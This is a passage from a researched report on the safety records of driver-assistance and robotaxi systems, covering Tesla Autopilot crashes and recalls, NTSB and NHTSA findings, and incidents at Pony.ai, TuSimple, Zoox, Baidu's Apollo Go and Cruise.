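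If the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for long enough, it displayed a message asking the driver to hold the wheel. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a louder one 10 seconds later. After another five seconds the car began to slow down in its lane, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017). In the software of spring 2016, the first message took between one and five minutes to appear at speeds above 45 mph. A car going 74 mph travels more than six miles in five minutes. At 45 mph or less, the message normally appeared only on certain curves. Drivers could reset the sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

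A driver can also keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road, and the NTSB called steering-wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for attention. Other carmakers also measured torque, but better methods were becoming available. Cadillac's 2018 system used a camera to track the driver's head, and a United Nations rule adopted for Europe would require a warning after 15 seconds with no hands on the wheel and a controlled switch-off after a minute.

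The other weakness was that Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was meant for. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was for limited-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps, but drivers could switch it on wherever the car detected lane markings. The car had data about the road from satellite positioning, maps and speed signs, which Tesla used to cap the speed. Autopilot could go no more than 5 mph over the limit on roads without a central divider, but up to 90 mph on divided roads, even where trucks could turn across them. Tesla therefore had most of what it needed to enforce its own operating limits, but chose to leave them as advice.

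### Williston, May 2016

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown, aged 40, was travelling east in a Model S on US 27A, a divided highway with side turnings, near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The collision tore off the car's roof and killed Brown.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed the message seven times and sounded the first chime six times. It never reached the second chime, so Brown had met the system's requirements while hardly touching the wheel.

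The software did not register the truck at all. According to NHTSA, automatic braking needed the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software had learned to recognize vehicles from pictures of their rear ends, and the radar was set up to detect objects moving in the same direction as the car, so neither recognized a trailer seen from the side. This limitation was common at the time. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed its 2016 braking systems for crossing traffic. A Mercedes that the agency tested alongside a Tesla did no better.

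An attentive driver could have stopped in time. NHTSA estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds, during which a car at 74 mph travels about 760 feet. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked firmly would have stopped in a little over 400 feet. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design allowed Brown to disengage from driving for so long and to use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

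Tesla told NHTSA about the crash on 16 May and told the public on 30 June, two days after the agency opened a defect investigation. The NTSB learned of the crash only through that investigation. The order that now requires prompt reports was not issued until five years later.

In September 2016 Tesla sent every car a software update, version 8. Above 45 mph, drivers with their hands off the wheel now got the first message after three minutes when following another vehicle and after two minutes on an open road. Drivers who got three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. If the rule worked as the NTSB describes it, Brown would have lost Autosteer well before the crash. NHTSA says the penalty applies only to drivers who do not respond adequately, in which case he might have kept it. The update still allowed drivers to use Autosteer on the road where he died.

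### The 40 per cent figure

NHTSA closed its investigation on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect. It reasoned that braking for crossing traffic was beyond the technology of the time and that Autopilot required the driver's full attention. It had also ordered Tesla to disclose what kinds of misuse its engineers had considered. Before the first death, they had anticipated that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. NHTSA counted this in Tesla's favour and concluded that the company appeared to have dealt with the risk. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

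The agency also found that the rate per mile of crashes in which an air bag deployed "dropped by almost 40 percent" after cars received Autosteer, a number Tesla would use for years. Two footnotes weaken this finding considerably. Only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before they got the feature, and the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was switched on.

Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis company in Maryland, asked for the data behind NHTSA's safety claim for Autosteer. NHTSA refused, and Autocar reports that the company got the data only after two years and the threat of a court case. The company's *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) then disputed the claim. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the company complained that the data were incomplete and that the agency had sometimes ignored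 them. For many cars, the mileage at which Autosteer was installed was missing.

Missing mileage can make a crash rate appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a group of cars had 10 crashes in 10 million miles before Autosteer and the same rate afterwards. If the records contain all 10 crashes but only 6 million of the earlier miles, the earlier rate looks like 1.67 per million, and Autosteer seems to have cut crashes by 40 per cent. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* reported that the rate rose by 59 per cent in the cars with complete records. That doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes, because the result covers only a subset of cars and, like the 40 per cent figure, mixes Autopilot miles with all the others. But it leaves little support for the 40 per cent figure.

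### What the NTSB asked for

In September 2017 the NTSB sent two recommendations to Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 systems. It asked them to add safeguards that would limit each system to the conditions it was designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that makers had added the safeguards limiting operating conditions. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so.

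The five other companies gave answers that the NTSB classed as acceptable. Tesla argued that operating limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment" (quoted in NTSB, 2021). That is at least arguable as a description of legal responsibility, but it is weak as engineering, since Tesla's own manual set limits and its software already worked differently on different types of road. The NTSB also pointed out that, under the SAE's guidance, Level 2 systems have limited operating conditions.

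### Mountain View, March 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died on 23 March 2018 on a freeway in Mountain View, California, the kind of road Tesla had intended Autopilot for. His Model X steered into the paved wedge between the freeway lanes and a left exit lane, sped up to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. A crash cushion should have softened the impact, but an earlier collision had wrecked it and the state had not repaired it.

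Enforcing the operating limits would not have saved Huang, because the software itself made the fatal steering error and only a driver who was watching could have corrected it. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to that error and to Huang's failure to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. It names Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. At the hearing in February 2020, the board also criticized NHTSA, which had guidelines for such systems but no firm rules (Beene and Levin, 2020, *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*). Without better safeguards, the board warned, "the risk for future crashes will remain" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*).

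By then Tesla was no longer taking part in the investigation. The NTSB normally makes a manufacturer a "party" to its inquiry, which means the company supplies technical staff and data and agrees not to publish findings before the board has checked them. This arrangement matters more than usual with Tesla, because in the Williston case only Tesla had the software to read the car's recorded data.

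Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) reports that Tesla published two statements within a week of Huang's death. The first blamed the damaged barrier for the severity of the crash and cited the 40 per cent figure. The second acknowledged that Autopilot had been on and said the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. On 10 April Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention. It added that, according to his family, he had known Autopilot to be unreliable at that exact spot. Tesla offered this as evidence against Huang, but it is also evidence that a customer had noticed the fault before the fatal crash.

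Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, removed Tesla as a party to the investigation the next day. In a letter to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, he called the statement incomplete and said that it "speculated as to the cause" (NTSB, 2018). Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn voluntarily because it believed in transparency and could not accept staying silent for more than a year. The board did take almost two years to finish the case. But according to Sumwalt's letter, Musk had said five days earlier that Tesla wanted to remain a party. And when NHTSA asked for information about Autopilot in 2021, Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire answer, according to *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021).

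### Delray Beach, March 2019

Less than a year after Huang's death, another Tesla drove under another trailer in Florida, killing the driver, a 50-year-old man. The details come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* and, for the last ten seconds, from Overdrive's *Tesla sedan’s Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*.

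| | Williston, 7 May 2016 | Delray Beach, 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Road | Divided highway with side turnings | Divided highway with side turnings |
| Truck | Turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing from a farm driveway at about 11 mph |
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Autopilot last switched on | About 6 minutes before impact | About 10 seconds before impact |
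| Driver's last recorded contact | Raised the set speed 1 minute 51 seconds before | Hands on the wheel just under 8 seconds before |
| Driver's braking | None | None |
| Distance travelled after impact | About 910 feet | About 1,680 feet |

The NTSB called the circumstances "very similar", and in both cases a truck driver had failed to give way, but the timing of the last few seconds was quite different. At Delray Beach the driver had taken his hands off the wheel for less than eight seconds. Tesla's improved warnings of 2016 would not have begun for about another two minutes, and even the United Nations rule would have allowed him 15 seconds. Tesla's main response to Brown's death, shortening the wait before a warning, therefore could not have helped here. A camera trained on the driver's eyes might have helped. If Tesla had blocked Autosteer on roads with cross traffic, the system would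 not have been in use in either crash.

The board was more critical this time, listing as contributing factors both Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such limits. Tesla had received the recommendation that would have covered this road about eighteen months before the crash.

### City streets, rolling stops and the Beta recall

Tesla expanded where its software worked instead of restricting it. In October 2020 it began giving selected owners "Full Self-Driving" Beta, trial software that also steered on city streets, made turns and responded to traffic lights. Tesla classed the beta as Level 2 too.

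NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars and fire engines. Days later, Musk announced a wider release of the Beta (Fortune, 2021). In October, Jennifer Homendy, who had succeeded Sumwalt at the NTSB, wrote to Musk that Tesla was expanding the release before fixing "the very design shortcomings" behind the earlier deaths (Insurance Journal, 2021). She said Tesla had still not responded to the 2017 recommendations.

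That same month, Tesla withdrew a new version of the Beta in less than a day after owners complained of false collision warnings (InsideEVs). It was slower to tell the regulator about fixes. After Tesla sent out an update to help Autopilot recognize emergency lights, NHTSA asked why it had not filed a recall, since a company that repairs a safety defect by software must declare it like any other defect. If it doesn't, the public has no record of the fault. Shortly afterwards, Tesla did file a recall for the false warnings, covering 11,704 cars.

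The next recall concerned a deliberate feature. From October 2020 the Beta included an optional "rolling stop", which let a car pass an all-way stop sign at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. According to Tesla's January 2022 filing, the car did this only if every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and it had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

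The software broke traffic law by design, at a speed and under conditions that Tesla had chosen. Many human drivers do the same, and Musk said there had been no safety issue because the car went on only when the way was clear. Tesla knew of no crashes. But the car relied on its own perception system to judge whether the way was clear, and a full stop protects people mainly when that judgement is wrong. The feature was on the road for 15 months. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable it in 53,822 cars.

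By February 2023 the Beta was in 362,758 cars, nearly seven times as many, and Tesla had to recall all of them. NHTSA said the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution, respond too slowly to changes in the speed limit, and pass a stop sign without fully stopping. The last fault suggests that removing the rolling-stop option had not fixed the behaviour, although Tesla described it more mildly, mentioning only how long the car stayed still at an empty junction. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall anyway, reporting 18 warranty claims that might be related and no known injuries. Musk objected to calling a software update a recall. Tesla stopped giving the Beta to new customers until the update was ready, a rare pause in its expansion, but existing users could keep using it.

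### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The investigation that began with parked emergency vehicles grew into a study of Autopilot as a whole. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, because there was too little information, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash fell outside the inquiry. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

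- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal and killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost grip, usually on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, apparently without realizing it, and the car drifted off the road.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how much time drivers had to react in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure it. The hazard was in view for five seconds or more in 59 of them, including 19 where it was in view for more than ten. In 82 per cent of a larger set of 135 crashes, drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing attention, as Brown had. One fatal crash happened at Warrenton,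 Virginia, in July 2023, seven years after Williston, when a new Model Y hit a truck that was turning across a rural highway.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and found it an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with software that was easy to switch on and would take on a great deal of the driving. In other cars, a driver could nudge the wheel and the lane-keeping would pause, then resume. Autosteer resisted the nudge and then switched itself off, which discouraged drivers from steering alongside it and helps explain the drifting crashes. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. In 2017 it had treated the name as outside its remit.

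The study's argument is based on a pattern of crashes in which drivers had time to act but did not. It does not establish that people crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla argued that the driver was responsible. The manual, the on-screen messages and an agreement that owners accepted before using Autosteer all included instructions to stay attentive. Tesla was right about how Level 2 divides the work, and NHTSA largely accepted its argument in 2017. But under American law a product can be defective if foreseeable misuse makes it dangerous. NHTSA had also said in 2017 that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind", and that long distractions like Brown's were uncommon but foreseeable. In 2023 it applied much the same principle and reached the opposite conclusion. The difference was the number of crashes, which supports the NTSB's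 complaint that NHTSA's approach meant waiting for harm.

Tesla also defended Autopilot with crash statistics. For the last quarter of 2022 it reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 1.40 million in Teslas without it, and a national average of one per 652,000. The comparison with the national average is badly flawed. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learns of a crash only when an air bag or a similar device fires, and that air bags deploy in just 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. If the national average is based on police-reported crashes, counting only those with air-bag deployments would change it to about one per 3.6 million miles. This correction is rough, because Tesla also counts crashes that set off only a seat-belt tensioner, but it removes most of Autopilot's apparent advantage. Some cars also sent no signal because they had no phone coverage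 or the crash broke the antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's data.

Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids the mismatch in what counts as a crash, but the comparison is skewed because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where all cars crash less often per mile. To isolate the software's effect, Tesla would have had to compare similar cars on similar roads, which its published averages did not do.

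### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA presented its conclusions to Tesla in meetings between 16 October and 4 December 2023. On 5 December, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", Tesla agreed to a recall to close the investigation. It filed the papers a week later, estimating that all 2,031,220 cars had the defect. Tesla described the defect cautiously, saying that in some circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by the driver.

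Tesla's remedy was a software update that varied with the car's hardware. It made the visual warnings more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off, so that drivers would be less likely to mistake which mode they were in. It also added checks when a driver engaged Autosteer, when the car was off a controlled-access highway, and when it was approaching a traffic light or stop sign. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

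The filing does not commit Tesla to keeping Autosteer off unsuitable roads, which the NTSB had asked for in 2017. Owners could still switch it on in places like Williston or Delray Beach, but under closer supervision. Tesla did not take any cars off the road or disable the feature before they received the update. New cars had the update from 7 December, and about 1.82 million of the recalled cars had received it by the end of March 2024, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query because cars with the new software had also crashed.

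## Pony.ai, TuSimple and Zoox: smaller developers after a crash, 2021 to 2026

Most developers are far smaller than Uber or Tesla. They own their vehicles, so they can ground them at once, but a start-up funded by investors can rarely afford a long halt. Pony.ai, TuSimple and Zoox each had a dangerous fault on American roads between 2021 and 2026. None of these faults killed anyone, and each company changed its software afterwards. The companies differed in whether they stopped driving first and how they explained what had gone wrong.

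### Pony.ai: a safety check that caused a crash

Pony.ai, a Chinese start-up with an American base in Fremont, California, had held a permit to test without a safety operator for about six months when one of its cars crashed. On the morning of 28 October 2021, the car, with nobody aboard, turned right onto Fremont Boulevard and began changing lanes to the left, according to the crash report quoted by The Robot Report. It then hit the central divider and a road sign. The crash injured nobody and involved no other vehicle.

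Pony.ai explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). A diagnostic check wrongly detected a mismatch in the car's location. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so two calculations of the same quantity can differ slightly. The check should have ignored such a small difference, but it treated the difference as a location error and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign.

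Pony.ai's engineers corrected the rounding code that evening and updated all three affected cars the next day. But the filing does not mention a minimal risk manoeuvre or any change to what the car does when its software shuts down while it is moving. The car's response to a shutdown was arguably the more serious weakness, because a different false alarm could have had the same result.

California's DMV suspended the driverless permit on 19 November, three weeks after the repair. The department had never suspended a driverless permit before. Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai's Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021) reported in mid-December that it was unclear why such a minor crash had led to the suspension.

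It is also unclear whether Pony.ai reported the crash to NHTSA on time. According to Pandaily (2022), the company said it had immediately reported the crash to the authorities, including NHTSA. NHTSA (2022) dates the first report to 12 November, 15 days after the crash, and lists three more by mid-December. The first report was about two weeks late if the crash counted as serious, but on time if the crash belonged in the monthly reports. In March 2022 the agency opened an audit of whether the reports were timely and accurate. Pony.ai said it had made a good-faith effort to comply.

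By then NHTSA had also told Pony.ai that it considered the software defective and asked for a recall. The company filed one on 3 March 2022, four months after the repair. Hope (2022), in *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*, reports that it was the first recall of an automated driving system. The recall changed nothing in the cars, but it put the rounding error on the public record. Pony.ai later lost its other California permit, for testing with safety operators, because the DMV had concerns about the driving records of three of the company's 71 operators. No repeat of the fault became public, but the suspension had ended driverless testing, where another shutdown would have mattered most.

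### TuSimple: an old steering command

TuSimple, a San Diego developer of self-driving trucks, went public in April 2021 at a valuation of $8.5 billion. That December, one of its trucks drove 80 miles in Arizona with nobody in the cab. Cheng Lu, chief executive until March 2022, took the run as proof of safety. "You can't do driver-out run if there's something you haven't figured out," he told WBUR (2022). Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, answered that the company's 6 million test miles were little evidence of safety because the country has one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

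WBUR published the exchange on 1 April 2022. Five days later a TuSimple truck with a safety operator and an engineer aboard veered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. The operator steered against the turn, and the crash only scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit.

The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) gives the most detailed account, drawing on the company's internal report. The crew switched the driving system back on without properly rebooting it. The system still held a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier, which it should have erased, and executed it. At 65 mph, a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command had been calculated for a stretch of road far behind it.

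TuSimple told the public that "a human error occurred", because its operators had not completed all the steps for re-engaging the system. The internal report also blamed the person in the cab, but it recorded the software's failure to erase the command as well. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who reviewed the evidence for the newspaper called it misleading to blame human error for everything. They named three common safeguards, any of which should have prevented the crash:

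- The system should refuse to engage unless it is working properly.
- It should ignore any command more than a few hundredths of a second old.
- It should never allow so sharp a turn at 65 mph.

The researchers had the stronger argument. People restarting a computer in a moving truck will sometimes miss a step, as this crew did, and nothing in the design caught the mistake. TuSimple's own remedy was the first safeguard on the list. The company eventually accepted that its computer system and the operator shared responsibility, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. Uber had also initially blamed "human error" when its car ran a red light in San Francisco.

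People familiar with the matter told the Journal that safety operators had earlier complained that turning the steering wheel did not always switch the system off, and that managers had dismissed the complaint. They also said TuSimple had planned 500 practice runs before the driverless trip and completed fewer than half. John Lindland, once its top safety official, had sued in March 2021, alleging that the company fired him for refusing to sign off on safety standards it had not met. TuSimple denied his allegations and said it had addressed "any and all legitimate concerns" before the driverless trip. Most of these accounts are anonymous or come from a party to a lawsuit, but the steering wheel complaint is specific and concerns the control the operator needed in Tucson.

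TuSimple grounded its trucks without an order from a regulator. It reported the crash to NHTSA, which published the report in June, but it did not immediately tell Navistar, the manufacturer helping it develop a truck for sale. Its public statement, quoted by CDLLife, came on 26 July, 111 days after the crash and after a trucking channel on YouTube had posted a video of the crash. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, investigated and closed the case without a penalty. According to TuSimple, NHTSA declined to open a separate investigation.

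The company's US business lasted another 20 months, but the crash was only one of its problems. In late 2022 the independent directors fired Xiaodi Hou, the founder who had replaced Lu. Ten days later Hou and his co-founder, who held most of the voting power, removed those directors and brought Lu back. The partnership with Navistar ended around the same time. Transport Topics' *TuSimple to Wind Down US Operations, Lay Off 150 Employees* reports a loss of $333.7 million for the first nine months of 2023. TuSimple began closing its US operations that December, and a year later it renamed itself CreateAI and turned to video games and animation.

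Shareholders sued TuSimple, accusing it of overstating its safety record and hiding three insiders' control of a Chinese competitor. The company settled for $189 million, as Stempel (2024) reports in *Self-driving truck company TuSimple settles fraud lawsuit for $189 million*. All the defendants denied wrongdoing. Regulators had not sought such a payment. The settlement covered both accusations, so it is unclear how much of the money was for safety. Still, the largest known cost of TuSimple's safety claims came from securities law, which protects investors rather than other drivers.

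### Zoox: five recalls and two pauses

Zoox belongs to Amazon and so has far more money than the other two. It builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel and also tests its software in converted Toyota SUVs with safety operators. It filed five recalls between March 2025 and July 2026, with unusually exact dates in the filings.

The first concerned sudden braking. In April 2024, motorcycles in Las Vegas and San Francisco each ran into the back of a Zoox test car that had braked harder than necessary. Zoox took interim measures within a day of each crash, according to the chronology it gave NHTSA, but argued for months that the braking was not a defect. NHTSA eventually linked the braking to four collisions, three of which injured someone (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). One of the four did not meet the criteria of the crash-reporting order, so NHTSA learned of it only by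 investigating.

The next two recalls followed collisions involving driverless cars. On 8 April 2025 an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had edged out of a driveway and stopped. The software had predicted with high confidence that the car would keep coming, and planned its path accordingly (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025)). A month later, in San Francisco, a person on an electric scooter rode into a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) shows that at very low speed the software could lose track of a person lying next to the car. Zoox told NHTSA about the second crash the next day and offered to discuss it, about a year and a half after Cruise had withheld part of what happened in a similar crash from regulators.

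The fourth recall concerned repeated, unnecessary crossings of lane lines near junctions. On 26 August 2025 a robotaxi turned too wide and stopped partly in the opposing lane. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 such crossings, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Some were perception failures, in which the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles. Others were badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic, at the expense of staying in lane.

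In the fifth case, on 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire. It braked hard and stopped, then backed out with remote assistance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 of the company's driverless cars.

The table counts days from each incident, or from the first of the two braking crashes.

| Incident | Pause in driving | Software fix complete | Recall filed |
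|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking, April 2024 | None recorded | Day 97 for test cars, day 197 for robotaxis | Day 323 |
| Collision with a car, 8 April 2025 | All driverless cars; slower areas reopened on day 2, the rest on day 9 | Day 9 | Day 23 |
| Fallen scooter rider, 8 May 2025 | All driverless cars, until day 13 | Day 13 | Day 14 |
| Lane crossings, from 26 August 2025 | None recorded | Partly on day 73, the rest on day 115 | Day 118 |
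| Smoke at a fire scene, 20 June 2026 | None recorded | Day 25 | Day 18 |

Zoox's two pauses compare well with the other companies' conduct. Both were voluntary and covered every driverless car, and Zoox limited the early restart in April 2025 to areas where cars stayed below 40 mph, after its analysis showed that the fault appeared only above that speed. But both pauses followed physical contact with another road user, and a company that waits for contact before it pauses is relying partly on other drivers to stop in time. Zoox apparently did not pause after any of 62 lane crossings, some of which left a car stopped in front of oncoming traffic.

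The faults did not delay Zoox's growth for long. In July 2026 NHTSA's head warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Zoox released its smoke update on 15 July. Two weeks later NHTSA allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). The approval requires extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw it.

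NHTSA closed its investigation into the hard braking in March 2025 after Zoox presented data showing that the update had resolved the problem. But Zoox's test drivers told the technology news site TechCrunch that the converted Toyotas were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Both accounts can be right, because the recall dealt with braking for a cyclist alongside and for a motorcycle passing between lanes, and the cars could still overreact to other things. Workplace-safety records for 2024 and 2025 list up to eight injuries to Zoox's drivers and 16 to Waymo's, mostly from sudden braking or swerving and none from a collision, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026). NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover such injuries.

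### Apollo Go in Wuhan

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, whose largest driverless operation was in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of the city's roads. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and a traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said the failure affected at least 100 cars. Police reported no injuries and said the likely cause was a "system failure". TechNode (2026) reports several rear-end collisions, emergency buttons that did not work and busy helplines. Not all the buttons failed, since one passenger told a Chinese newspaper that a customer-service agent had answered within seconds and that the door opened normally.

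The fullest public explanation is in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), which reports that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping where they were. This is dangerous when a hundred cars do it at once on ring roads and elevated highways, though it is reasonable for a single car on a quiet street. As in Fremont, a protective response created the hazard. A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle failures of communications or remote assistance on their own.

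Apollo Go stopped taking ride requests throughout Wuhan, which its customer service confirmed on 1 April. No published order shows whether Baidu or the city made that decision. China also suspended robotaxi authorizations and restored them in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). The company kept expanding abroad. Baidu (2026) announced the start of road tests in London on 28 July, while its Wuhan service was still closed. In early August, passengers found they could again call cars in a few outlying districts.

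The city's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to publish the findings of its investigation and the company's corrective measures. When 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on the restart in September, Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed, or answered a news outlet's questions about either. By contrast, American law requires a company that declares a defect to file a chronology, so the public can look up the day Zoox found the cause of a collision that hurt nobody. Chinese regulators may have received an equally full account from Baidu, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at the company had seen a smaller outage before 31 March, or whether the cars now on Wuhan's roads would stop again if they lost their connection.

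## Cruise: rapid expansion and the San Francisco crash, 2022 to October 2023

Cruise ran a far larger driverless fleet than Pony.ai or Zoox, and built it quickly. General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016 and owned about 79 per cent of it. Cruise began giving driverless rides in the city in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

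Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, wrote the most detailed account of the crash. Cruise (2024) published it, with many passages blacked out, alongside a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators.

### Three recalls and a growing fleet

Cruise's first recall followed a crash on 3 June 2022. One of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic when another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight and hit it. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), this had happened once in more than 123,560 such turns. Cruise disabled these turns and shrank its service area until it updated the software on 6 July, then gradually brought the turns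 back. It filed the recall in August, after NHTSA suggested this was the proper way to inform the public.

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise cars after three rear-end collisions, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*.

Cruise's next recall followed a crash on 23 March 2023, when one of its cars ran into the back of a San Francisco bus built in two hinged sections. The software had detected both sections, but then the rear one hid the front one from view. It calculated the bus's path as if the hidden front were still moving forward and the rear would follow, so the car braked too late. Cruise installed a fix within two days. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, traces the fault to a software update released on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash.

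Cruise made both repairs quickly, and in the first case it also narrowed its operating limits. But each repair dealt with the crash that had just happened. Cruise's filings for both recalls and for the one that followed the October crash use the phrase "this singular incident". Meanwhile, the number of driving systems covered rose from 80 in June 2022 to 300 in March 2023 and 950 in the third recall. In both early crashes, the software wrongly predicted what another vehicle would do, which suggests a broader weakness than either filing describes.

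City officials complained that Cruise cars kept stopping in traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews, and that the city could not easily find out how often. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that San Francisco officials had criticized Cruise and Waymo for trying to keep basic operating data confidential. The state issued the permits, so the city could object to them but could not refuse them. Officials in Austin, where Cruise was also starting up, said Texas law left them in the same position.

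In November 2023, The Intercept reported from internal documents that Cruise had known its cars had trouble recognizing children and large holes in the road, and had kept them driving. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and had its lowest tolerance for any risk of hitting them, but it did not say whether its software could meet those aims.

### August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had opposed the expansion, and the hearings had been bitter. Two days later the Los Angeles Times reported that a long line of stalled Cruise cars had clogged streets in the North Beach district.

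On 17 August, at about 10 p.m., a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on its way to a call. An ambulance took the car's passenger to hospital with non-severe injuries, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The same night, an empty Cruise car collided with another vehicle elsewhere in the city. Cruise said that buildings at the junction hid the fire engine until it was close (Tech Brew, 2023). Human drivers also face blind corners, but they can hear a siren and slow down before they see anything.

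Within two days, the DMV asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night until the department had finished investigating and the company had taken "appropriate corrective actions". Hull (2023) called this an order, but the department said it had "requested" the cut, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. The difference matters because the department did not yet have the power to shrink a fleet. Cruise agreed to the cut but maintained that the company "positively impacts overall road safety", according to Highways News' *San Francisco*.

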